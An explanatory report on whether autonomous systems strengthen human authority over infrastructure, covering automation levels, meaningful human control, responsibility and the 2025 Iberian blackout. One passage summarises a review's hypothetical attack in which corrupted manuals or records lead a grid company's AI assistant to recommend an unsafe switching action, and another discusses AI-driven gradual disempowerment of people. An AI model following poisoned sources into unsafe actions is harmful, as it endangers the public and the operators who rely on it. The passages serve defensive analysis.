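# Whether autonomous systems can strengthen human authority over complex infrastructure

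## What human authority over infrastructure means

Infrastructure is the equipment and organisation behind services a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, hospital care, roads and air traffic. Much of it now includes autonomous systems, which choose and carry out actions within some range without a person deciding each one. Some of these systems use artificial intelligence (AI), but many do not. Human authority over infrastructure is people's recognised right to decide what these systems are for and how they may act, together with the practical means to enforce those decisions.

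Researchers disagree about whether autonomous systems weaken or strengthen human authority over infrastructure. On the pessimistic side, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge coined the phrase "ironies of automation" in 1983 to describe how machines take over the easy parts of a job and leave people with harder ones. Optimists answer that delegation lets people govern processes they could never control by hand. Engineers, economists and philosophers each discuss the question in their own terms, which only partly overlap.

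### Why nobody runs these systems by hand

The electricity grid is the clearest example of infrastructure that people can't run entirely by hand. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, because the wires store next to no energy. When a line short-circuits, the current can wreck equipment in well under a second. A protection relay, a device that measures current and voltage, detects the fault and triggers a circuit breaker. A fast relay and breaker clear the fault within a few cycles of the current, each lasting 20 milliseconds on a 50-hertz grid. A person needs longer than that just to notice a warning light. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, lists millisecond load balancing and the prevention of cascading electrical failures as tasks for which people are physically too slow.

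Slower layers of control sit above the relays. Automatic controllers adjust the output of power stations over seconds, control-room operators switch lines and change schedules over minutes, and regulators rewrite the rules over years. Engineers call it supervisory control when people set targets and monitor while machines handle the moment-to-moment control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is an early treatment that reviews how people operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Steering every joint of an arm through murky water over a poor signal is slow and tiring. Under supervisory control, the operator gives the arm a short task, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong.

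In a hospital, the obstacle is more often volume and continuity than speed. A patient on a ventilator needs a breath every few seconds, day and night. A nurse could supply those breaths for a while by squeezing a bag, but could do nothing else in that time. So a clinician chooses the pressure, the rate and the alarm limits, and the ventilator delivers the breaths.

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft by issuing clearances, which pilots and autopilots carry out. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) describe two controllers who share one sector of airspace. One plans while the other works tactically on the radar picture, and together they find and resolve conflicts between aircraft. If the computers that process flight plans and radar tracks stop, the controllers can keep working, but with far fewer aircraft.

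The fast layers do not outrank the slow ones. A relay trips at a certain current because an engineer chose that threshold, perhaps years earlier. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-risk Industrial Systems*, therefore counted three agents of control in an industrial plant: the designer, the operator and the automatic control system. They also warned designers against trying to plan responses ever more completely in advance, because the operator can no longer make decisions that the designer has already fixed.

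The fast layer of a system sometimes acts too quickly for the layers above to control it. On 6 May 2010, stock-trading programs, together with other factors, produced a "flash crash" in share prices. Flemisch and colleagues use it as an example of lost control because the programs acted at a speed and on a scale that people could not manage. Regulators had authority over the market, but their new rules came only after the crash.

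### Automation, autonomy and the levels between

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a person used to carry out. Protection relays and lifts both fit this definition. Plain automation gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger, whereas an autonomous system chooses among several actions according to conditions. The boundary is blurry, and it does not depend on whether a system uses AI. A program that reads an X-ray and prints a score may use very advanced AI and still have no autonomy, because it takes no action.

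Sheridan and Verplank's report also introduced a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use. In the form usually cited, the computer gives no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options, then narrows them, then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. At level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. The reporting requirement weakens over the next two levels, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person altogether.

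*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different level, so a machine's gain in one need not be the person's loss across the whole task, as a single scale suggests. Grid software might collect thousands of measurements and compute the state of the network with no human help, but only suggest a switching plan and leave the switching to an operator. It would be near the top of the scale for the first two functions and near the bottom for the other two. Whether the operator has gained or lost authority depends on what the software leaves out of the information it presents, which the levels do not measure.

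A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until someone approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while someone monitors it and can interrupt. Sharma and Pursiainen add two more modes. With the human *out of the loop*, a fully automated system runs within safety constraints fixed beforehand. With a *human in command*, a person sets the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the system must refer a matter to a person.

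The scheme matches modes of human control to tasks. Split-second stabilisation of a grid can run without a person. Steady operation and predictive maintenance need someone on the loop, restoring service after an outage needs someone in it, and a crisis needs people in command. The scheme draws on standards and earlier literature rather than trials, so it is better read as a reasoned allocation than as a finding about what works. It does make it easier to see that the modes can coexist. The engineer who sets a relay's threshold is out of the loop for every trip and still in command of the relay. Conversely, a clerk can be formally in the loop but have little command over the outcome if they must approve several hundred machine recommendations an hour.

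### Authority, control, ability and responsibility

In everyday speech, "control", "ability", "authority" and "responsibility" can be used interchangeably. Flemisch and colleagues define control as having enough influence over a situation that it develops, or stays, the way the controller prefers. Control requires the ability to perceive what is going on, work out what to do and act. Authority is what someone is permitted to do or to order others to do. Responsibility means being assigned a duty beforehand and having to answer for it afterwards.

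In a grid control room, ability, authority, control and responsibility can rest with different parties. A trainee may know how to open a breaker but lack permission to do it. The shift supervisor has permission but might not operate a switch all night. If someone opens the wrong breaker, the company answers to the regulator. A sensible design gives nobody responsibility beyond their authority or authority beyond their ability. The worst violation is to make a person take all the blame for a job done entirely by a machine.

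A machine's abilities and permissions can likewise differ. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems built on language models for diagnosing and repairing faults in online services. Fourteen only advised a human engineer, and six could investigate but change nothing. Two had what the survey calls write authority, meaning that they could alter the running service, but both were limited to a narrow range of changes. Neither had been through a controlled comparison in live operation. The survey graded each system by the behaviour its developers had evaluated, so companies may privately run systems with wider permissions. Still, the count illustrates that a machine has authority only if somebody grants it, however capable the machine is.

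People can also grant authority without noticing. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows much less than a subordinate will often approve whatever the subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority even though the manager keeps the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole were writing about firms, but the mechanism also applies to machines. Law, contract or a job description assigns formal authority over an infrastructure system. *Effective authority* is the ability to make one's decision take effect in the time available, and someone with no independent information, or with two seconds to object, has little of it.

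Even cautious designers make exceptions to human authority when time is short. The FAA standard requires that automation never remove the user from the command role. It also says automation should not veto a user's actions without a means of override, "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision". Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, go further, arguing that the common demand for final human authority over automation is correct in some contexts and wrong in others.

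### Meaningful human control

Philosophers came to the same problem through the debate over robots that select and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners and diplomats in that debate settled on the demand for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers an account intended for civilian machines as well. It starts from the observation that having a human in the loop is not enough, since someone whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on controls nothing that matters.

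Their account draws on guidance control, a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The theory holds that people can be responsible for an outcome they could not have prevented when it happened, if the process that led to it was their own and responded to reasons. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still to blame for it, having chosen to drink before driving. The theory suits infrastructure well because the decisive human choice often comes long before the event.

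The first of two conditions for meaningful human control, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of a passenger who wants a self-driving car to get home before a football match starts. The passenger also wants to arrive unhurt, and other road users want the car to obey the stop signs. A car that responded only to the passenger's wish to be home in time would not meet the condition.

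*Tracing* requires that any outcome can be followed back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. After an Uber test car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, people asked whether the safety driver, the engineers, the company or the legislators were responsible. Kozlovski explains that designating the driver would not be enough to achieve tracing, because the driver would also have needed suitable training and a car built so that a person could act on that responsibility.

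The account leaves open whether a person must understand the machine's usual behaviour or its inner workings. Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons sometimes don't single out a best action. Suppose a grid must cut off one of two districts, one with more elderly residents and the other with a water-pumping station. A system could respond to every relevant reason and still have no basis for choosing between them. Unless someone decides how to break such ties, the designer's default determines the outcome. Taken literally, neither condition requires that anyone be able to stop the machine or run the service without it, which is a serious omission for a service that has to continue through a failure.

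### Five powers

A more practical working test of human authority is which of the five powers below people have. This report assembled them from the literature above. The first, setting goals and limits, comes from the idea of a human in command. The next three come from the FAA standard, which calls for automation that keeps users informed, allows a manual override and leaves them able to work manually if it fails. The fifth, accountability, comes from tracing. The table applies the test to an office building in which a thermostat system opens and closes the heating valves.

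| Power | The building manager has it when | The manager lacks it when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To set goals and limits | she chooses the daytime temperature and a minimum that keeps the pipes from freezing | the supplier has locked the schedule |
| To know what is happening | the screen gives measured temperatures and faults | the screen gives only the target temperature |
| To intervene in time | a switch on site shuts the heating off | only a contractor can do it, and he comes on Monday |
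| To take over or do without the system | staff can turn the valves by hand or bring in heaters | nobody remembers which valve serves which floor |
| To hold someone to account | records and a contract tie each setting to a person or firm | owner and supplier blame each other, and no log exists |

What counts as "in time" depends on the process. A building cools over hours, so waiting for the contractor may do no harm in October but may burst the pipes in January. A short circuit happens too fast for anyone to intervene. People still have authority over relays, but the third power belongs to the engineers, who can change a relay's settings before the next fault, rather than to the operator on duty.

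### Whose authority

The operator on shift, the organisation that runs the service, and the public, through its government, each hold some authority over infrastructure. An operator acts within minutes, an organisation changes its procedures over weeks or months, and a government acts mainly through laws, licences and inquiries, which take years.

An autonomous system can move authority from one holder to another while the total looks unchanged. Suppose the owner of fifty buildings connects them to a central controller. Head office can now see readings from every floor and lower the temperature everywhere with one instruction. At the same time, the manager on site may lose her switch. An inspector might gain authority if the controller keeps logs that the old thermostats didn't, or lose it if the supplier treats those logs as a trade secret.

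People who share authority over a system can also weaken one another's control without any change to the machine. An operator may have a working stop button, good information and a written right to use both. But if her employer questions her about every stop that proves unnecessary, she will learn to wait, and eventually she will stop the machine too late.

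## The two arguments, premise by premise

People who think that autonomous systems erode human authority rarely state their whole argument in one place. Psychologists supply the part about skill, philosophers and social scientists the part about blame, and political theorists the part about dependence. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines take over the routine work of running a service.
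2. People who stop doing that work lose the skill to do it and their awareness of what is going on.
3. The same people must still handle the rare moments that defeat the machine, which are also the hardest.
4. Organisations, and eventually the public, come to depend on the machine and can no longer do without it.
5. So people keep their authority on paper and lose it in practice.

The argument that autonomy strengthens authority is shorter:

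1. Someone who can't act fast enough or widely enough to affect a process has no effective authority over it to lose.
2. A machine that does the fast, wide work makes the goal that a person chose achievable.
3. Delegation also frees people's attention for setting goals and dealing with exceptions.
4. So people have more effective authority with the machine than without it.

Both sides accept that machines take over routine work. They disagree about what then happens to the people.

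### The operator's skill and awareness

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) mainly discusses the operators of automated process plants, with pilots as a second case. Her first irony is that designers try to remove operators because they regard them as unreliable, but designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of trouble in a plant. Designers also can't remove the operator completely, because there are some tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator is left with those tasks, which nobody planned as a job.

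An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots the other way. This manual skill depends on timing and a feel for the size of an adjustment, which fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She will also struggle to tell whether a fault or her own last adjustment is making the plant behave oddly. And she usually takes over because something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than normal.

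Automation also weakens operators' ability to diagnose faults. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and those in manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to assess it. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which would hide the loss of skill for a generation.

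Monitoring is also hard for people. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to write down readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

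If a computer does a job because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, the person can't verify its decisions as they happen. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, and she may have no good basis for that either. So the most successful systems, which almost never need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

In her five-page paper, Bainbridge reasons from other people's studies to explain how people could lose effective authority, but she doesn't measure how often they do. Later experiments on people taking over from automation, and studies of doctors' unaided performance after their clinics adopted AI, test the mechanism more directly.

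An optimist can answer that a lost skill matters only if somebody will need it. Lift passengers don't know how to work a lift by hand, and building owners didn't lose authority over their lifts when the last attendants left. This is a good answer for lifts because a stopped lift is usually safe. Bainbridge made much the same distinction, saying that a plant should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Her problem arises with processes that somebody has to stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight, and much infrastructure is of this kind.

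The other answer is to maintain operators' manual skills. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. She also found it odd to drill operators in following procedures and then rely on their intelligence when the procedures don't cover a situation. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's sense of irony, a solution that makes its problem worse, to the way human factors engineers rely on training, procedures, design and automation to solve such problems.

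### Who answers for the machine

Holding someone to account is one of the five powers, and philosophers disagree about whether autonomous machines leave too few people responsible or too many. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people divide responsibility for an ordinary machine. The operator is responsible for harm that follows when the machine behaves as its operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it behaves differently.

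A machine that keeps learning after delivery disrupts this division. One of Matthias's examples is a group of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, whose software adapts to the traffic by trial and error. Idle lifts should wait on floor 34 during a week-long conference there, but not afterwards. The software makes errors as it learns. Suppose one of them leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The building's staff gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the software would do that day. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. He doesn't think closer supervision can help where the machine has better information than its supervisor, or handles too many variables too fast. He also doesn't expect society to give up such machines.

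*AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion by asking who owes an explanation, which is a weaker demand than asking whom to blame. Kiener's model case is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but he caused the death and had a duty to guard against it, so the parents may demand that he answer for his part. If software drives the lorry, the people involved include the engineers who wrote the control program, the testers who searched it for weaknesses, the compliance officers who checked it against the standards, and the designers who decided which warnings the user would see. Many of them meet Kiener's test because they helped cause the harm and had a duty to guard against it. The practical difficulty is then dealing with so many answerable people.

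Kiener is more convincing on this point for most infrastructure. Protection relays and many plant controllers don't learn in service, so their makers can still predict how they will behave, and the organisations that run them have clear duties to prevent harm. But explanations after an accident don't give anyone control in advance, so a regulator could get a full account from every firm involved and still have no means of preventing the next one.

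Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a person a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for a system they had little control over. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators, misled by their instruments, believed there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator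 of the cooling-water level, so operators had to infer it from a separate tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also known about the clogging for weeks.

Optimists can also cite this accident. A local journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps running, which would make human override the danger. But the operators could intervene without being able to know what was happening, so overriding the system was close to guessing. The accident is evidence against giving people the power to override a system without the information they need to use it, but it doesn't show that they would have been better off without that power.

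Elish finds the pattern in aviation law. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over it, although software does most of the flying. Certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is recorded as being at fault. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, has made a related criticism of laws that require human oversight of government algorithms.

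Elish relies on a few famous accidents and on American news coverage, so her article can't establish how common moral crumple zones are. She also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six known patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A slow, thorough inquiry can evidently protect an operator from early blame.

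### How institutions come to depend on machines

The fourth premise of the erosion argument is that the organisation above the operators also loses its ability to change or replace the system. If it kept that ability, operators' skills could disappear without the public losing anything. *Autonomous Technology* (1977), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, is a classic account of how this loss happens. Winner argued, without attributing wills to machines, that large technical systems need particular conditions to work, and that the people who rely on them set about supplying those conditions. In time they adjust their aims to fit the available means, which Winner called reverse adaptation. For example, a grid company might buy planning software to connect wind farms faster, and end up preferring the sites that the software happens to model well.

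Philosopher John Danaher uses *algocracy* to mean governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so shape how people can take part in them. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) borrows its structure from an argument by David Estlund about rule by experts. If good outcomes are what make a public decision legitimate, and one group reliably knows best how to reach them, it seems to follow that this group should decide. Danaher replaces the experts with software. If an algorithm allocated hospital beds better than any committee, officials who cared only about outcomes would have good reason to defer to it, even if nobody could follow its reasoning.

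Danaher thinks a legitimate procedure must let the people it affects understand it and contribute to it, however good its outcomes. He is pessimistic about the remedies, and thinks that both resisting algocracy and adapting people to it would risk other things we value. His subject is lawmaking, courts and regulation. For infrastructure, his argument therefore bears mainly on the authority of the public and its regulators, and less on that of control-room operators, who may have no objection to an opaque forecast that keeps being right.

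*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies a similar argument to whole societies. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does the work that gives people this leverage, people can lose influence gradually, without any machine seizing power. Losses in one area can cause losses in another, for example if firms enriched by automation lobby for laws that favour more of it. The forecast is about AI that could replace people across most of the economy, which is very far from a grid with automatic voltage control. But it raises the question of what would make the operators of such a grid listen to the public.

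Depending on a service is different from depending on one particular controller, which weakens the objection that people have depended on electricity for over a century and still govern it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that long delegation could end in permanent disempowerment, but point out that delegation alone doesn't establish this. People may still hold effective decision rights, have replacements available and run institutions that can revise the arrangement. A pessimist will reply that these safeguards cost money every year and seem useless almost every day. A utility that hasn't run without its control software for ten years may still list "manual operation" in its emergency plan but have no one who could carry it out.

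*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes a scenario that combines dependence with the operator's problem. A grid company uses an AI assistant that looks up manuals, incident records and network notes. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks routine. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms approves it. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which slows the recovery.

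This scenario is a hypothetical example from the review, which recommends limiting the AI's permissions and connections, keeping a way to reverse its actions, and requiring human approval at set points. Approval is the weakest of these protections here, because the operator in the scenario did approve. Isolating the AI and being able to reverse its actions would limit the damage even when nobody is paying attention.

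### Speed, reach and Ashby's law

The case for strengthening begins with the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, stated in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" means the number of different states something can take. Roughly, a controller can hold a result steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

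Suppose the voltage at a substation can drift to any of nine positions, from four steps below its target to four steps above. The operator can shift it up three steps, shift it down three, or leave it alone. If the voltage is two, three or four steps too high, she shifts it down, and it ends up one step low, on target or one step high. She does the reverse when it is too low, and leaves it alone when it is within one step of the target. Her three responses reduce nine possible disturbances to three possible results.

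No cleverer rule can do better. With nine disturbances and three responses, she must use at least one response for three or more disturbances, and the same shift from three different starting points gives three different end points. In general, where one response never turns two disturbances into the same result:

number of possible results ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

To hold the voltage exactly on target every time, she would need nine responses. She would also need to act faster. If the voltage drifts again every ten seconds and she takes a minute to read the meter and act, the drift she is correcting will be gone, and her shifts may do more harm than good. She has full formal authority over the voltage but almost no effective authority. An automatic regulator with nine settings and a one-second response would hold whatever target she picked. Installing it would give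 her effective authority that she never had by hand.

Critics can accept the arithmetic and still ask why the process is so fast. Physics makes a short circuit fast, and people can't change that. But the 2010 flash crash was fast because traders had installed fast programs, and regulators could have required slower ones. So the machines helped create the problem that is used to justify them. Winner's reverse adaptation often works this way, which weakens the claim that people had no authority to lose. Bainbridge argues that even when physics sets the speed, nobody should build a process that can fail within seconds if it has no reliable automatic protection and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

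Ashby's law also applies to the person supervising the regulator. The regulator might read the voltage too high, read it too low or stick at one setting. If she can only switch it off, her response to any of these faults leaves the voltage uncontrolled. She needs enough responses, such as a spare sensor, a second regulator or a practised manual procedure, to cover the ways the machine can fail.

### Whether delegation serves the chosen goal

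The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman plotted human control and computer automation on separate axes in work that led to his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022). In his framework, a system can have a lot of both, whereas many people assume, as the ten-level scale suggests, that each gain in automation reduces human control. A bicycle has a lot of human control and little automation. An airbag is the reverse, since nobody could decide to inflate one in time. A modern camera has a lot of both. It sets focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can change the settings.

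Shneiderman's axes show that high automation and high control can coexist, which is enough for the strengthening argument at this point. They don't show how often that happens in a power station or a hospital. They also describe a design at one moment, whereas the erosion argument concerns years of use. A photographer who never learned about exposure still has the manual dial, but she has in effect lost control of exposure. A bad photograph does little harm, so nobody has a strong reason to keep her in practice.

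*Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (Woods, 2015), a talk that looks back on 35 years of research, supports both sides. David Woods, a systems engineer, says that autonomy extends human reach in perception, action, speed, persistence, size and scale, but also opens gaps between responsibility and authority. He says this is because machines are literal-minded: they act on a model of the world and can't detect when that model has stopped fitting. Suppose a dam's level gauge has stuck at "high". The automatic controller opens the gates, as it should for that reading, and may flood the valley below. Someone has to notice the mismatch, and that person will have to answer for the flood. But the controller has authority over the gates unless its designers provided a quick way to redirect it.

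Woods lists questions that people ask when they work with such systems, including what the machine is doing, what it will do next and why it won't let them do what they need. Developers tend to reply that the system performed as designed, which can be true even when the users' complaints are valid. Woods gives his conclusions in the talk without the data behind them, so it is better evidence about which problems recur than about how serious they are. He thinks designers go wrong when they treat a machine as a substitute for a person and leave the rest of the work unchanged. He wants machines that coordinate with people, rather than machines with less autonomy. On that view, delegation serves the chosen goal only if the people responsible can redirect the machine when circumstances change.

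### What people do with freed attention

The evidence on attention is mixed, and some of the strongest evidence for the optimists comes from Bainbridge's own paper. She describes an experiment by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot planned more deeply during aircraft emergencies, presumably because they no longer had to fly by hand. They planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, which the autopilot was handling for them. In a simulator study by Ephrath and Young, an autopilot worked better than manual control in a complex cockpit but worse for a single simple task. Elsewhere, Ephrath reported a case where computer aid worsened performance because the operator still made the decisions and then had to check the computer's as well.

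Elish rejects the general claim. She cites research in which pilots' awareness fell as automation increased, and says that more free time doesn't necessarily lead to higher-level thinking. Woods adds that automation creates new mental work, often at the wrong moment. These objections leave a narrower premise, that relief helps people who have too much to do, provided that they have something worth thinking about and know which tasks the machine has taken. A quiet night shift may meet none of these conditions. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to stay through the night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

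### Where the two arguments predict different things

If either argument is right, automation should work well on an ordinary day, so a long record of smooth service isn't evidence for one over the other. The two arguments lead to different predictions about what happens when the machine fails, when someone wants it to do something different, and when people try to establish who was responsible.

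| What happens | If people are losing authority | If people are gaining authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine stops without warning | Staff recover less of the service, or recover it more slowly, than they could before automation | Staff run a reduced service that they have planned and practised |
| The machine makes a plausible mistake | People approve it, or object too late | People notice through independent information and stop it in time |
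| The owner or regulator changes the goal | People bend the new goal to suit the machine | Engineers change the settings and the machine's behaviour follows |
| Routine work falls | The employer cuts staff, or operators sit and watch | Operators plan further ahead and handle exceptions better |
| Someone comes to harm | Blame goes to the nearest operator, whatever he could control | Records lead to whoever chose the limits and the design |

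For a fair comparison, the baseline in these tests should be people doing today's job without the machine. An alert expert with unlimited time is too high a standard, and a control room from 1960 had an easier grid to run. Some services have no such baseline because nobody ever did the work by hand at the present speed and scale. Tests of those services can show whether people can redirect the machine or survive its failure, but not whether it took away a skill.

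In its first years, an automated service still employs people who remember how to run it manually, and they may handle an emergency that their successors could not. A successful recovery is therefore stronger evidence for the optimists if the staff who managed it learned the job after the service was automated.

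## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, convened 49 experts to find out why. Their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over twenty years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

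Some of the equipment that could have lowered the voltage was manual, and control room operators couldn't switch it fast enough. Many of the automatic devices followed settings that drove the voltage higher. The blackout is therefore evidence of the risks of both too little automation and the wrong kind.

### Voltage, reactive power and shunt reactors

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV), and most of Europe keeps such lines between 380 and 420 kV. Higher voltages can damage equipment, so relays disconnect it before that happens.

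The voltage depends largely on reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, lines and coils store a little energy in electric and magnetic fields and return it within the same cycle. This back-and-forth flow does no useful work, but it adds to the current in the wires. Engineers measure it in megavars (Mvar) and useful, or "active", power in megawatts (MW). By convention, electric fields produce reactive power and magnetic fields absorb it. Where there is a surplus, the voltage rises.

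A transmission line's electric field produces reactive power, and its magnetic field absorbs it. The electric field depends on voltage, which varies much less than current, while the magnetic field grows with current. A lightly loaded line therefore produces more reactive power than it absorbs, and the surplus raises the voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), explains that sunny days favour high voltage because local solar panels meet local demand, so transmission lines carry less. Solar panels supplied more than half of all generation in Spain and Portugal just before the collapse, according to figures that the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025) presented to the Texas grid operator.

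A shunt reactor is a large coil that operators can connect between a line and earth to absorb reactive power and lower the voltage. It is either on or off, while generators can make finer adjustments. The regulator in a conventional power station responds in a few tenths of a second, and the inverters that connect solar panels and many wind turbines to the grid can respond as quickly.

Spanish rules didn't ask wind and solar farms to do this. They ran at a fixed *power factor*, the ratio of active power to the combined total, which engineers call apparent power:

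apparent power = √(active power² + reactive power²)

A plant that produces 100 MW at a power factor of 0.98 has an apparent power of 100 ÷ 0.98, or about 102 MVA. If it is absorbing reactive power, it absorbs √(102² − 100²), or about 20 Mvar. If its output falls to 50 MW, the fixed ratio reduces the absorption to about 10 Mvar. The lines leaving the plant also carry less power, so they absorb less reactive power too. Both changes raise the voltage. The plant should then absorb more to hold the voltage down, but it doesn't, because its reactive power depends only on its output.

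The inverters could in principle have absorbed more reactive power than their fixed power factors required. One rated at 102 MVA could absorb almost 89 Mvar while producing 50 MW. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) says that most grids with a lot of renewable power gave up fixed power factors ten to twenty years ago. Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish power companies with a stake in the dispute over blame, paid for that review.

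### From the oscillations to the collapse

The trouble began with oscillations in power and voltage across the grid. From 12:03 to 12:08, a converter in southern Spain drove an oscillation of 0.63 cycles a second. From 12:19 to 12:22, whole regions of the European grid oscillated against each other about once every five seconds.

Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol: they cut Spain's exports, reconnected lines inside Spain and changed the control of the direct-current link to France. The oscillations died down, but the voltage rose because lower exports left the lines more lightly loaded and each reconnected line added reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kV. The trade magazine POWER drew the following sequence from the panel's 472-page report.

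| Time | Event | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants at fixed power factor reduce output | 500 MW lost |
| Same period | Smaller wind and solar plants ramp down or disconnect | 208 MW lost |
| Same period | Net demand on local grids rises, partly because rooftop solar trips | 317 MW added demand |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off the plants behind it | 355 MW lost |
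| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW lost |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW lost |
| 12:33:19 | Iberian generators begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | – |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip, after the link to Morocco | – |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, goes | – |

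The order of events is better established than the megawatt figures. *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025), a presentation by Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, gives about 1,170 MW for the last group of plants instead of 928 MW.

The Granada transformer tripped although the 400 kV line above it was at 417.9 kV, within the normal European range. The relay was measuring the transformer's lower-voltage side, where a fixed transformer setting made the voltage proportionally higher. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), a study by two engineers at Vanderbilt University, this trip mattered so much because the plants behind the transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. The 500 MW reduction by the large plants over the previous minute had removed only about 100 Mvar of absorption. After the trip, the voltage rose at other plants, their relays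 disconnected them as well, and each disconnection raised the voltage further.

### Reactors that people switched by hand

At 12:32 the operators had about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity connected. ENTSO-E's panel found that they couldn't connect the rest in time because someone had to decide on and carry out each switching operation. The shortage was worse in the south, where the collapse started. Connected reactors there absorbed about 1,300 Mvar, while reactors that could have absorbed another 2,700 Mvar were disconnected.

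EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching operations that affected the voltage that morning, mostly of reactors and lines. Control rooms usually have software that checks every five or ten minutes whether the grid could survive a fault. An operator who switches several devices between checks is working on a grid that the software hasn't yet assessed. EPRI couldn't establish which tools Red Eléctrica's control room had or how they performed that day.

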